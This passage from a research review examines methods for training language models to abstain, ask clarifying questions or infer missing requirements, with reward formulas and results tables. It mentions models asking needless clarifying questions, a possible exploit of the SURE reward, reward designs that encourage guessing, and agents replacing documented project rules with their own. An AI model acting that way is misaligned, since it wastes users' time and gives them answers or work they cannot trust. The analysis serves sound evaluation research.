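where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A separate rule later withholds answers with low confidence, as in selective answering. In their experiments with the smaller model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a probe, so it is unclear whether a model could learn to state it in words. This approach suits facts that a model may not know. It suits the prednisone question less well, because there is no single right dose to reward and a low confidence score doesn't tell the owner what is missing.

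### Noticing a gap and acting on it

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, study cases where a model detects that information is missing but answers anyway. They used a language model to judge whether each chain of thought mentioned the missing information, and separately checked whether the final answer abstained. In all 200 abstentions they sampled, the model had detected the problem first, so the detection-to-abstention gap is the detection rate minus the abstention rate.

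Before training, the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected missing information in 52.9% of cases but abstained in only 21.1%, a gap of about 32 percentage points. Ordinary GRPO with a reward for abstaining raised the abstention rate to 63.6%. The detection rate after this training is 77.8% in the paper's discussion but 69.4% in its main results. The remaining gap was therefore about 14 points or 6, and if the lower detection rate is correct, ordinary GRPO had already closed most of the original gap.

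The Judge-Then-Solve method makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. In one example, Jenny gives away a third and a quarter of a pizza and eats two slices, and the question is how many slices are left. The model lists what it knows, notes that the total number of slices is missing, and gives the verdict "unanswerable". It must then stop reasoning and tell the user what is missing.

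The researchers warmed up the model on 1,091 examples written in this format, then used GRPO with a reward that has four parts:

- **Format:** 1 if the response has the required structure.
- **Consistency:** 1 if the final reply agrees with the verdict.
- **Task:** 1 for abstaining on an unanswerable question or correctly answering an answerable one, −1 for abstaining on an answerable one, and 0 for any other answer.
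- **Length:** up to 0.1 more or less, applied only to failures. It favours shorter reasoning when the model should have abstained and longer reasoning when it got an answerable question wrong.

The −1 makes the model more reluctant to abstain. Let b be the probability that a question is unanswerable and a the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. Abstaining earns b − (1 − b) on the task part and answering earns (1 − b)a, so abstaining pays when

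$$b > \frac{1+a}{2+a}$$

With a = 0.5, b must be above 60%, compared with one third when abstaining on an answerable question isn't penalised. But this penalty also encourages guessing on hard problems. If all the information is present and the model can't find the answer, a wild guess scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1. The method therefore teaches a model to recognise when a question lacks information, but not to admit when it can't work out the answer.

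The table gives results on maths problems and parts of *AbstentionBench*. The last two columns cover answerable questions.

| | Detects | Abstains | Attempts an answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 100% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.7% | 52.7% | 99.4% | 90.3% |
| Prompt to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 99.6% | 89.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
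| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 69.4% | 63.6% | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| Prompt to check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 94.7% | 93.4% |

Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated the gap in both models. It also cut the average response to an unanswerable question from more than 2,600 tokens to about 350. The required format accounts for part of this, because a model that has written "unanswerable" may not go on to solve the problem. Abstention is therefore a better measure of success than the gap.

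By that measure, the DeepSeek model improved greatly. Its selectivity rose from 0.52 with ordinary GRPO to 0.81. Qwen3's rose only from 0.63 to 0.67, and Qwen3 scored 0.65 with the prompt alone. It also detected missing information no more often than it did with the prompt.

The drop in correct answers may be larger than the last column shows. Another variant has a correct rate of 89.0% although it attempted only 76.8% of the questions, so "correct" apparently refers only to attempted questions. If so, the share of all answerable questions that the DeepSeek model got right fell from 91.8% to about 80%, and Qwen3's share fell from 97.5% to about 88%. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

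Training with ordinary GRPO on the same data did not seem to damage performance on hard maths. Given eight attempts at each of 450 competition problems, Qwen3 solved two more than before training and the DeepSeek model solved five more. Both models also wasted less of their reasoning on repeated self-doubt.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* compares how people and reasoning models allocate their effort. The researchers recruited 126 people and analysed responses from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person saw six questions from a pool of 24, decided whether each was answerable, and typed an answer or explained what was missing.

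People recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, though they were better at recognising answerable ones. The estimated difference in time spent on the two kinds was 3%, but the data are compatible with a difference of up to about 20%, so the study doesn't show that people put equal effort into both. The instructions had warned participants that some questions had no definite answer.

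Reasoning models abstained less reliably than people, and their chains of thought were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. In one analysis, they detected that something was missing within about the first quarter of the chain.

The researchers also compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions from the same families. The gap between success at answering and success at abstaining was larger in the reasoning models, which the researchers attribute to reasoning training. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the *AbstentionBench* results, but the gap also grows when a model gets better at answering, so a larger gap alone doesn't show that abstention got worse.

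Their remedy, called SURE, penalises reasoning that continues after the model has noticed the gap. If a chain of thought has n sentences and sentence k is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where acc is 1 for a correct answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10 and eventually abstains. If it writes 40 sentences, it earns 0.625, and if it stops after 12, it earns 0.917. A wrong response never earns more than 0.5 and a right one always earns more than that, so a model can't profit from being brief but wrong.

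A model could exploit this reward by noticing the gap later instead of stopping sooner. The researchers checked for this and found that the models mostly shortened the reasoning that came after they noticed it.

The experiments trained three models with about 4 billion weights and one with 8 billion, and compared SURE with a reward for accuracy alone and with a simple length penalty. The table gives averages across the four models.

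| | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |

SURE shortened the reasoning by 44% on average. The paper's abstract reports an average gain in abstention of 14.7%, while its results section gives 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points. But all three rewards improved abstention considerably, so most of that gain probably comes from training on unanswerable questions. SURE's particular advantage is that it saves a lot of computation while losing less accuracy than the simple length penalty.

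### Rewarding more useful replies

A plain "I don't know" doesn't tell the user what is wrong with the question. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards five kinds of reply differently. Its method, ACA-RL, uses PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing the responses in a group. The paper's 274-question benchmark ranks replies in the same order as the reward.

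| Reply | Reward in training | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing information | 1.0 | 100 |
| Answers conditionally | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstains | 0.3 | 50 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 | 25 |
| Answers with made-up information | −1.0 | 0 |

This order is debatable, since a conditional answer can be more useful than a question, as in the prednisone case. (Whether a question is worth the user's time is a separate issue, which this reward ignores.)

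The researchers had a language model make 120,000 training problems by mapping the steps of a solution and then removing or altering a condition that the solution needs. After a warm-up, they trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture in which about 30% of the problems lacked a premise.

| | Behaviour score | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.81 | 83.69% | 37.08% |
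| Rewarded for correct answers only | 8.66 | 93.85% | 64.58% |
| Also rewarded for "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.02% | 63.33% |
| ACA-RL | 51.73 | 91.50% | 64.16% |

Training on answerable problems alone made the model much more likely to invent information, as *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* also reports. ACA-RL reversed this effect and scored only 2.35 points lower on school maths than answer-only training.

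But a model that abstained every time would score 50 on this benchmark, so 51.73 is not strong evidence of more helpful replies. The simpler reward for "I don't know" reached 48.72, and a difference of three points on 274 questions could easily be chance. The advantage was larger for Qwen3-14B, at 57.20 against 49.43. For Qwen3-8B, the clearer benefit of ACA-RL was preserving more of the model's accuracy on school maths.

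In a smaller experiment with 10,000 training problems, Tong and colleagues varied the share that lacked a premise.

| Share lacking a premise | Behaviour score | School maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.28 | 92.49% | 63.33% |
| 30% | 43.79 | 90.14% | 60.83% |
| 50% | 53.19 | 82.10% | 52.56% |

Moving from 30% to 50% raised the behaviour score by about nine points but lowered the score on each maths test by about eight. The researchers do not report how much of that drop came from the model abstaining on solvable problems.

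Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, instead require the model to explain why it can't answer. In one of their questions, the model is given cos(arctan x) = x and has to find x² + y, but y is never defined. The model earns 0.3 for replying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for identifying y as the problem. It loses 1 point for abstaining on an answerable question.

Splitting the reward also keeps GRPO working once abstention becomes common. If all four responses abstain and abstaining alone earns 1, every advantage is 0. With the split reward, if only one of the four abstentions includes a correct explanation, that response has an advantage of 1.73.

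They used Qwen2.5-3B, warmed it up on 4,600 examples and then applied GRPO. The table compares several versions on their own test.

| | Declines unanswerable | Also explains why correctly | Declines answerable | Correct on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Warm-up only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
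| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 53.3% |
| Both | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Both, no penalty for declining answerable | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Both, no unanswerable questions in reinforcement learning | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

In these results, a warm-up was necessary for behaviour that the original model almost never produced. The original model already declined 9.4% of the unanswerable questions, which was often enough for reinforcement learning to increase this behaviour without a warm-up. The version trained without a warm-up had the highest selectivity, 0.53 against 0.48 for the full method. But the original model correctly explained the problem only 0.6% of the time, and without a warm-up it hardly learned to do so. Similarly, in ACA-RL, abstention appeared early in training, while conditional answers and questions to the user became common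 more slowly.

The penalty for declining answerable questions mostly made the model more likely to answer. Removing it raised abstention on both answerable and unanswerable questions and left selectivity almost unchanged, at 0.46.

Liang and colleagues say that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, and the model did improve on its original accuracy of 48.8%. But it scored about ten percentage points lower than the version whose reinforcement learning included no unanswerable questions. Prompting with five examples, only one of them unanswerable, also achieved much of the improvement without training.

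### Other questions, other judges and larger models

Most of these methods learn from problems that researchers have deliberately altered, and some of the alterations are unnatural. One of Tong and colleagues' benchmark questions defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n for numbers "less than 10" and then asks for [11]. The benchmark treats this as unanswerable, although many readers would assume the definition also applies to 11. A model trained to spot a deleted number may not notice a missing scope or preference, which are among the details users in Wen and colleagues' study most often had to add.

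Liang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of familiar and unfamiliar questions. On their own test, which resembles the training data, the share of unanswerable questions their model declined rose by 58.7 percentage points. On two other tests, it rose by 10.1 and 9.1 points. The share of answerable questions it declined also rose slightly on the first of these, from 15.3% to 16.8%, and they don't report this figure for the second. Gu and colleagues trained their models mainly on maths and also tested them on history, science and medicine. Their main results combine all the subjects, so they don't show how much the method helps in each one, for example when a medical question leaves out a patient's symptoms.

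The prompt may also explain some of the abstention. In both training and testing, the SURE researchers told every model that the question might lack information and to abstain if so. They tried other wordings only informally, so it is unclear whether the models would abstain equally well for a user who gives no such hint. An earlier experiment showed that a model can learn to abstain only when the prompt tells it to.

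Another weakness is the use of language models as judges. If a judge wrongly accepts certain phrases as abstentions, training will encourage those phrases, and a test that uses the same judge will count them as successes. SURE used the same Qwen model to compute rewards and mark the test. Tong and colleagues used the same set of categories for training and testing, though people agreed with their judge on 95% to 98% of a sample of replies from other models. Liang and colleagues used a small judge in training and a stronger one, o4-mini, in testing. Wei and colleagues marked their CRAG results with three different judges, which put the share of wrong answers between 18.2% and 20.2%, so their main result doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

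The trained models are also small by current standards, with between 1.5 and 30 billion weights. Larger models have room to improve. Several leading models that Gu and colleagues tested without further training abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions. GPT-5 scored 20.07 on Tong and colleagues' benchmark, far below the 50 it would have earned by always abstaining.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a much lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that developers can reduce guessing in their largest models. But the benchmark measures finished models, so it can't show whether rewarding abstention caused the drop. It also tests recall of facts a model may not know, whereas Judge-Then-Solve, ACA-RL and Abstain-R1 mainly train a model to notice when a question lacks information needed to answer it.

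## When should a model ask instead of assume, and can it learn to?

Every request leaves something out. Someone who wants a birthday poem rarely specifies its length or whether it should rhyme, and a model that asked about every such detail would be tiresome to use. A sensible default saves time, and the user can ask for changes after seeing the result.

### Weighing a question against a guess

Let q be the probability that the model's best assumption is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. If the reply would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

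$$qL > c$$

Suppose a request has two possible readings. Acting on the wrong one wastes ten minutes of the user's time, and answering a question takes one minute. If the readings are 70% and 30% likely, assuming the more likely one wastes 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes on average, so the model should ask. If they are 95% and 5% likely, assuming wastes only half a minute on average, so the model should go ahead and state its assumption. The table adds two variations.

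| Situation | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings 70/30 | 30% | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | Ask |
| Readings 95/5 | 5% | 10 minutes | 0.5 minutes | Assume and say so |
| 70/30, but the user spots the stated assumption early | 30% | 2 minutes | 0.6 minutes | Assume and say so |
| 95/5, but an error destroys two days' work | 5% | 960 minutes | 48 minutes | Ask |

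Stating an assumption helps the user catch a mistake sooner, but it helps less if an agent mentions the assumption only after an hour of work. When an action is irreversible, even a small chance of error can justify asking first.

The safest assumption may also differ from the most likely one. In the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user wants them deleted and a 20% chance that they want them tidied into a folder. If wrongly deleting the files wastes eight hours and wrongly tidying them wastes two minutes, the expected loss is 96 minutes for deleting and 1.6 minutes for tidying. A model that can't ask should therefore tidy the files.

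A question is worth less if the reply may not help. If r is the chance that the reply settles the matter, the condition becomes rqL > c. In the 70/30 case, a vague question with a 25% chance of settling the matter saves 0.75 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes.

The rule also depends on the model's estimate of q, so a model that is confident in a wrong reading will not ask.

### What developers want their models to do

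OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it argues that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model given an unclear request should cover the plausible readings if possible, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. It should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have made.

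The Spec illustrates this with examples. The first four in the table come from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* and the last from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

| Situation | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| A user who asked for help to stop impulse orders of sweets now wants a chocolate fondant | Ask once, then order it if the user confirms |
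| The same user wants cupcakes for their child's class | Order them without asking |
| The model may pay a supplier's regular bills under $5,000 without asking, but the bank details have changed | Stop |
| A user wants a marketing plan for a restaurant group they have discussed before | Use the restaurants' names without asking again |
| A user who once mentioned wanting predictable hours is comparing job offers | Use that priority, but show the assumption so that the user can correct it |

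These examples fit the rule well. Most changes of bank details may be innocent, but a payment to a fraudster is hard to recover, so a short delay is worthwhile. In the job offers example, the user can easily correct a visible assumption.

Mowshowitz objects that in many of the new examples several considerations favour the same answer, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. The cupcake order is arguably one of these easy examples, since it is plainly not an impulse purchase for the user. An example with a 20% chance of error and a moderate loss would be more useful. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the new Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports.

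Anthropic has a comparable document, Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and says Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue more.

### When the user doesn't know the answer

Asking the user works only if the user has the missing information. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, give the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the shop's logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so the new module would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so the agent can't learn it by asking a question such as "How many times should I retry?" and has to read the logs.

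Liu and colleagues therefore argue that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what the task requires, alongside the code, records and experiments available to it. Instead of asking or assuming, the agent can use these other sources to work out what is needed without taking up the user's time.

They examined 100 real coding sessions to see how often this matters. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project. An agent that investigated thoroughly could have avoided about half of these follow-ups, but would have needed the user's help with the rest. However, a requirement that looks inferable in hindsight may not have been obvious at the start.

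The researchers built TiGanEval to test whether agents do this. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. The opening instruction covers at most two of the five, and the agent can discover the others in the project. A language model plays the user, and after each unsuccessful submission it sees one practical consequence, such as a double charge, and writes a new instruction. The table shows how often four of the models met all five requirements.

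| Model | Full instruction | Partial, first submission | Partial, by fourth submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |

The eight strongest models succeeded on their first submission 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the partial instruction than with the full one. The drop looks so large partly because missing one requirement counts as failure. MiMo-v2.6-Pro met 94.1% of individual requirements with the full instruction and 69.4% with the partial one, a fall of about 25 points. If the five requirements were independent, a model that met each one 94% of the time would meet all five 73% of the time, and at 69% it would meet all five 16% of the time.

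The prompt in these runs told the models to treat the instruction as evidence and to ask when necessary. It raised the share of requirements met on the first submission by 16 to 34 points compared with a prompt that told them to infer nothing beyond the instruction. This shows that inference helps. It doesn't show that the first prompt improves on a model's ordinary behaviour, because the comparison prompt prohibited inference.

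In many of the 100 failed runs the researchers examined, the agent had found the evidence but failed to use it. In 21, the agent ran a check that printed the problem, then never fixed it. In another 25, it replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own, and in 10 it followed the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. Making the agent write a plan first didn't help. Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 21.9% to 17.2%, and the researchers found that agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

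TiGanEval shows that asking the user can't replace investigation. It doesn't measure how well agents decide when to ask, because its simulated user doesn't have the missing requirements.

### Giving a question credit for the reply

When the user does know the answer, training a model to ask is difficult because a question becomes useful only after the user replies. Judged on its own, a question may look worse than a confident answer. Earlier methods therefore simulated later turns of the conversation. In 2024, Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi used these simulated turns to relabel preference data, so that a question could be preferred for the answer it led to. CollabLLM (2025) used rewards to train models in multi-turn conversations with simulated users.

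Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, distinguish deciding whether to ask from asking something useful. In one of their examples, a user asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", learned nothing new and gave a wrong figure. A model trained with their method, CIGAsk, asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

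During training, the model can ask up to three questions before answering. GPT-4o plays the user and has access to the intended reading. It is instructed to supply only the detail requested, never the answer itself, and to object if the question is vague.

CIGAsk uses GRPO with three kinds of reward. One is for the final answer, based on how many words it shares with the correct one. Another is for each question, based on how much the user's reply helps a frozen copy of the model, whose weights stay fixed during training, to predict the correct answer y:

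$$\text{IG} = \ln P_{\text{frozen}}(y \mid \text{with the reply}) - \ln P_{\text{frozen}}(y \mid \text{without the reply})$$

If the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is ln 4, or 1.39. If the reply to a vague question leaves the probability at 20%, the gain is 0. The method limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3.

The frozen copy keeps the scoring standard constant. When the researchers instead had the model score its own questions during training, it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous questions, and its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

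This reward mainly teaches the model which clarifying questions are better, because GRPO compares the gains within a group of attempts. If only one attempt includes a clarifying question, there is nothing to compare it with, so its credit is 0. A third reward therefore teaches the model when to ask, using labels for whether each question it is given is ambiguous.

| | Asks | Doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
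| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

Let b be the probability that a question is ambiguous. On this reward alone, asking earns 0.3b − 0.3(1 − b) on average and not asking earns −0.3b, so asking is better when b is above one third. Failing to ask when the question is ambiguous lowers the reward by 0.6 compared with asking, and asking when it is clear lowers the reward by 0.3 compared with not asking. This two-to-one ratio is the same whether the user is choosing a font or deleting a database.

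### How often CIGAsk asks needlessly

The main test, PACIFIC, has 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. All the models in the table are versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The answer score runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt lets the model choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
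| Supervised warm-up only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without credit for useful replies | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for when to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |

When prompted, the model asked more often about clear questions than ambiguous ones, which is worse than asking at random. CIGAsk reached a selectivity of 0.61. The last two rows support the idea that the two rewards have different effects. The model rarely asked without the reward for when to ask. Removing the credit for useful replies hardly changed selectivity (0.60), but it lowered the average score on conversations that included a question from 0.768 to 0.700.

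Still, most of the trained model's clarifying questions were probably unnecessary. Only about 16% of the questions in PACIFIC are ambiguous. Given 100 questions with that mix, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about 61% of its requests would be unnecessary. The claim that CIGAsk avoids over-asking is therefore overstated for this version.

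The method did much better on another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and 3.1% of clear ones. With the same mix of ambiguous and clear questions, about 17% of its requests for clarification would be needless. Its answer score was slightly lower, at 0.774. The researchers report one run for each version, so part of the difference could be chance, but the training doesn't seem to lead inevitably to frequent needless questions.

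The Qwen model also asked clarifying questions less often on two sets of general knowledge questions it hadn't trained on, at rates of 5.6% and 9.4%. Some of its clarifying questions were reasonable, such as asking which year a user meant by "this month" in a question about the Oscars. When told to answer directly, it scored about as well as the original model, so the training doesn't appear to have damaged its ordinary question answering.

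A fixed penalty for needless questions can't account for how disruptive each interruption is. SGP, a method that Li and colleagues use for comparison, has an adjustable penalty for interruptions. This is closer to the rule for asking, but a model would also need to estimate how much harm a wrong assumption could do.

### Questions in booking conversations

In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to ask questions while booking restaurants, hotels and trains. They used GRPO with two rewards. The first is for marking off the reasoning and the question in the required format. The second comes from a language model that judges whether the question is relevant, clear and specific. Neither reward depends on whether the booking succeeds.

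| Method | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 25.63% | 8.12 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.78% | 7.32 |
| Preference tuning | 45.73% | 5.92 |
| SpeakRL | 46.17% | 5.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.08% | 6.28 |

SpeakRL completed 20.5 percentage points more tasks than prompting did, in shorter conversations, so a well-chosen question can save time. It was also tested against preference tuning, which compared successful conversations with failed ones that lacked the necessary questions. The results don't show that reinforcement learning is better than preference tuning, because the difference of 0.44 points is smaller than the reported variation in either method (3.23 points for preference tuning and 1.25 for SpeakRL).

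Acikgoz and colleagues don't report how often the model asked needless questions. Their rewards don't penalise such questions, and the format reward gives full credit only to replies that contain a question. They acknowledge that this could encourage excessive questions. The shorter conversations suggest that the model didn't keep asking indefinitely, but it could still have asked one needless question in each.

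### Simulated users and real ones

Both methods used simulated users for training and testing, and these are more cooperative than many people. CIGAsk's simulated user always knows what it meant, answers briefly and never loses patience. In the SpeakRL experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations, played the user and, in the main set-up, judged the questions. A model trained this way may learn to ask questions that Claude rates highly and answers well. The test conversations also drew on the same part of the dataset as the training conversations.

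Li and colleagues checked how much the choice of simulated user matters by repeating the training with two smaller models in place of GPT-4o.

| Simulated user | Answer score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.783 | 0.636 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.677 | 0.332 |

The method works without GPT-4o but needs accurate replies. In eight conversations the researchers checked by hand, the 7B model's reply matched the intended meaning every time and the 3B model's only once. When asked which expense the user meant, the 3B model named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. The frozen copy then gives a sensible question little credit, because the reply points to the wrong answer.

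Real users make such mistakes too, and some don't know what they want until they see a draft. Liu and colleagues regenerated 30 of their simulated user's messages five times each and found that 96% conveyed exactly the information the user was supposed to have. This shows that the simulator kept to the information it was given, but not that people would react the same way.

Neither CIGAsk nor SpeakRL has results from live conversations with people. A useful trial would give people their own incomplete tasks and compare a trained model with the original. It would need to record the total time each person spent, including time answering questions and correcting wrong assumptions, because a model could complete more tasks and still waste its users' time.
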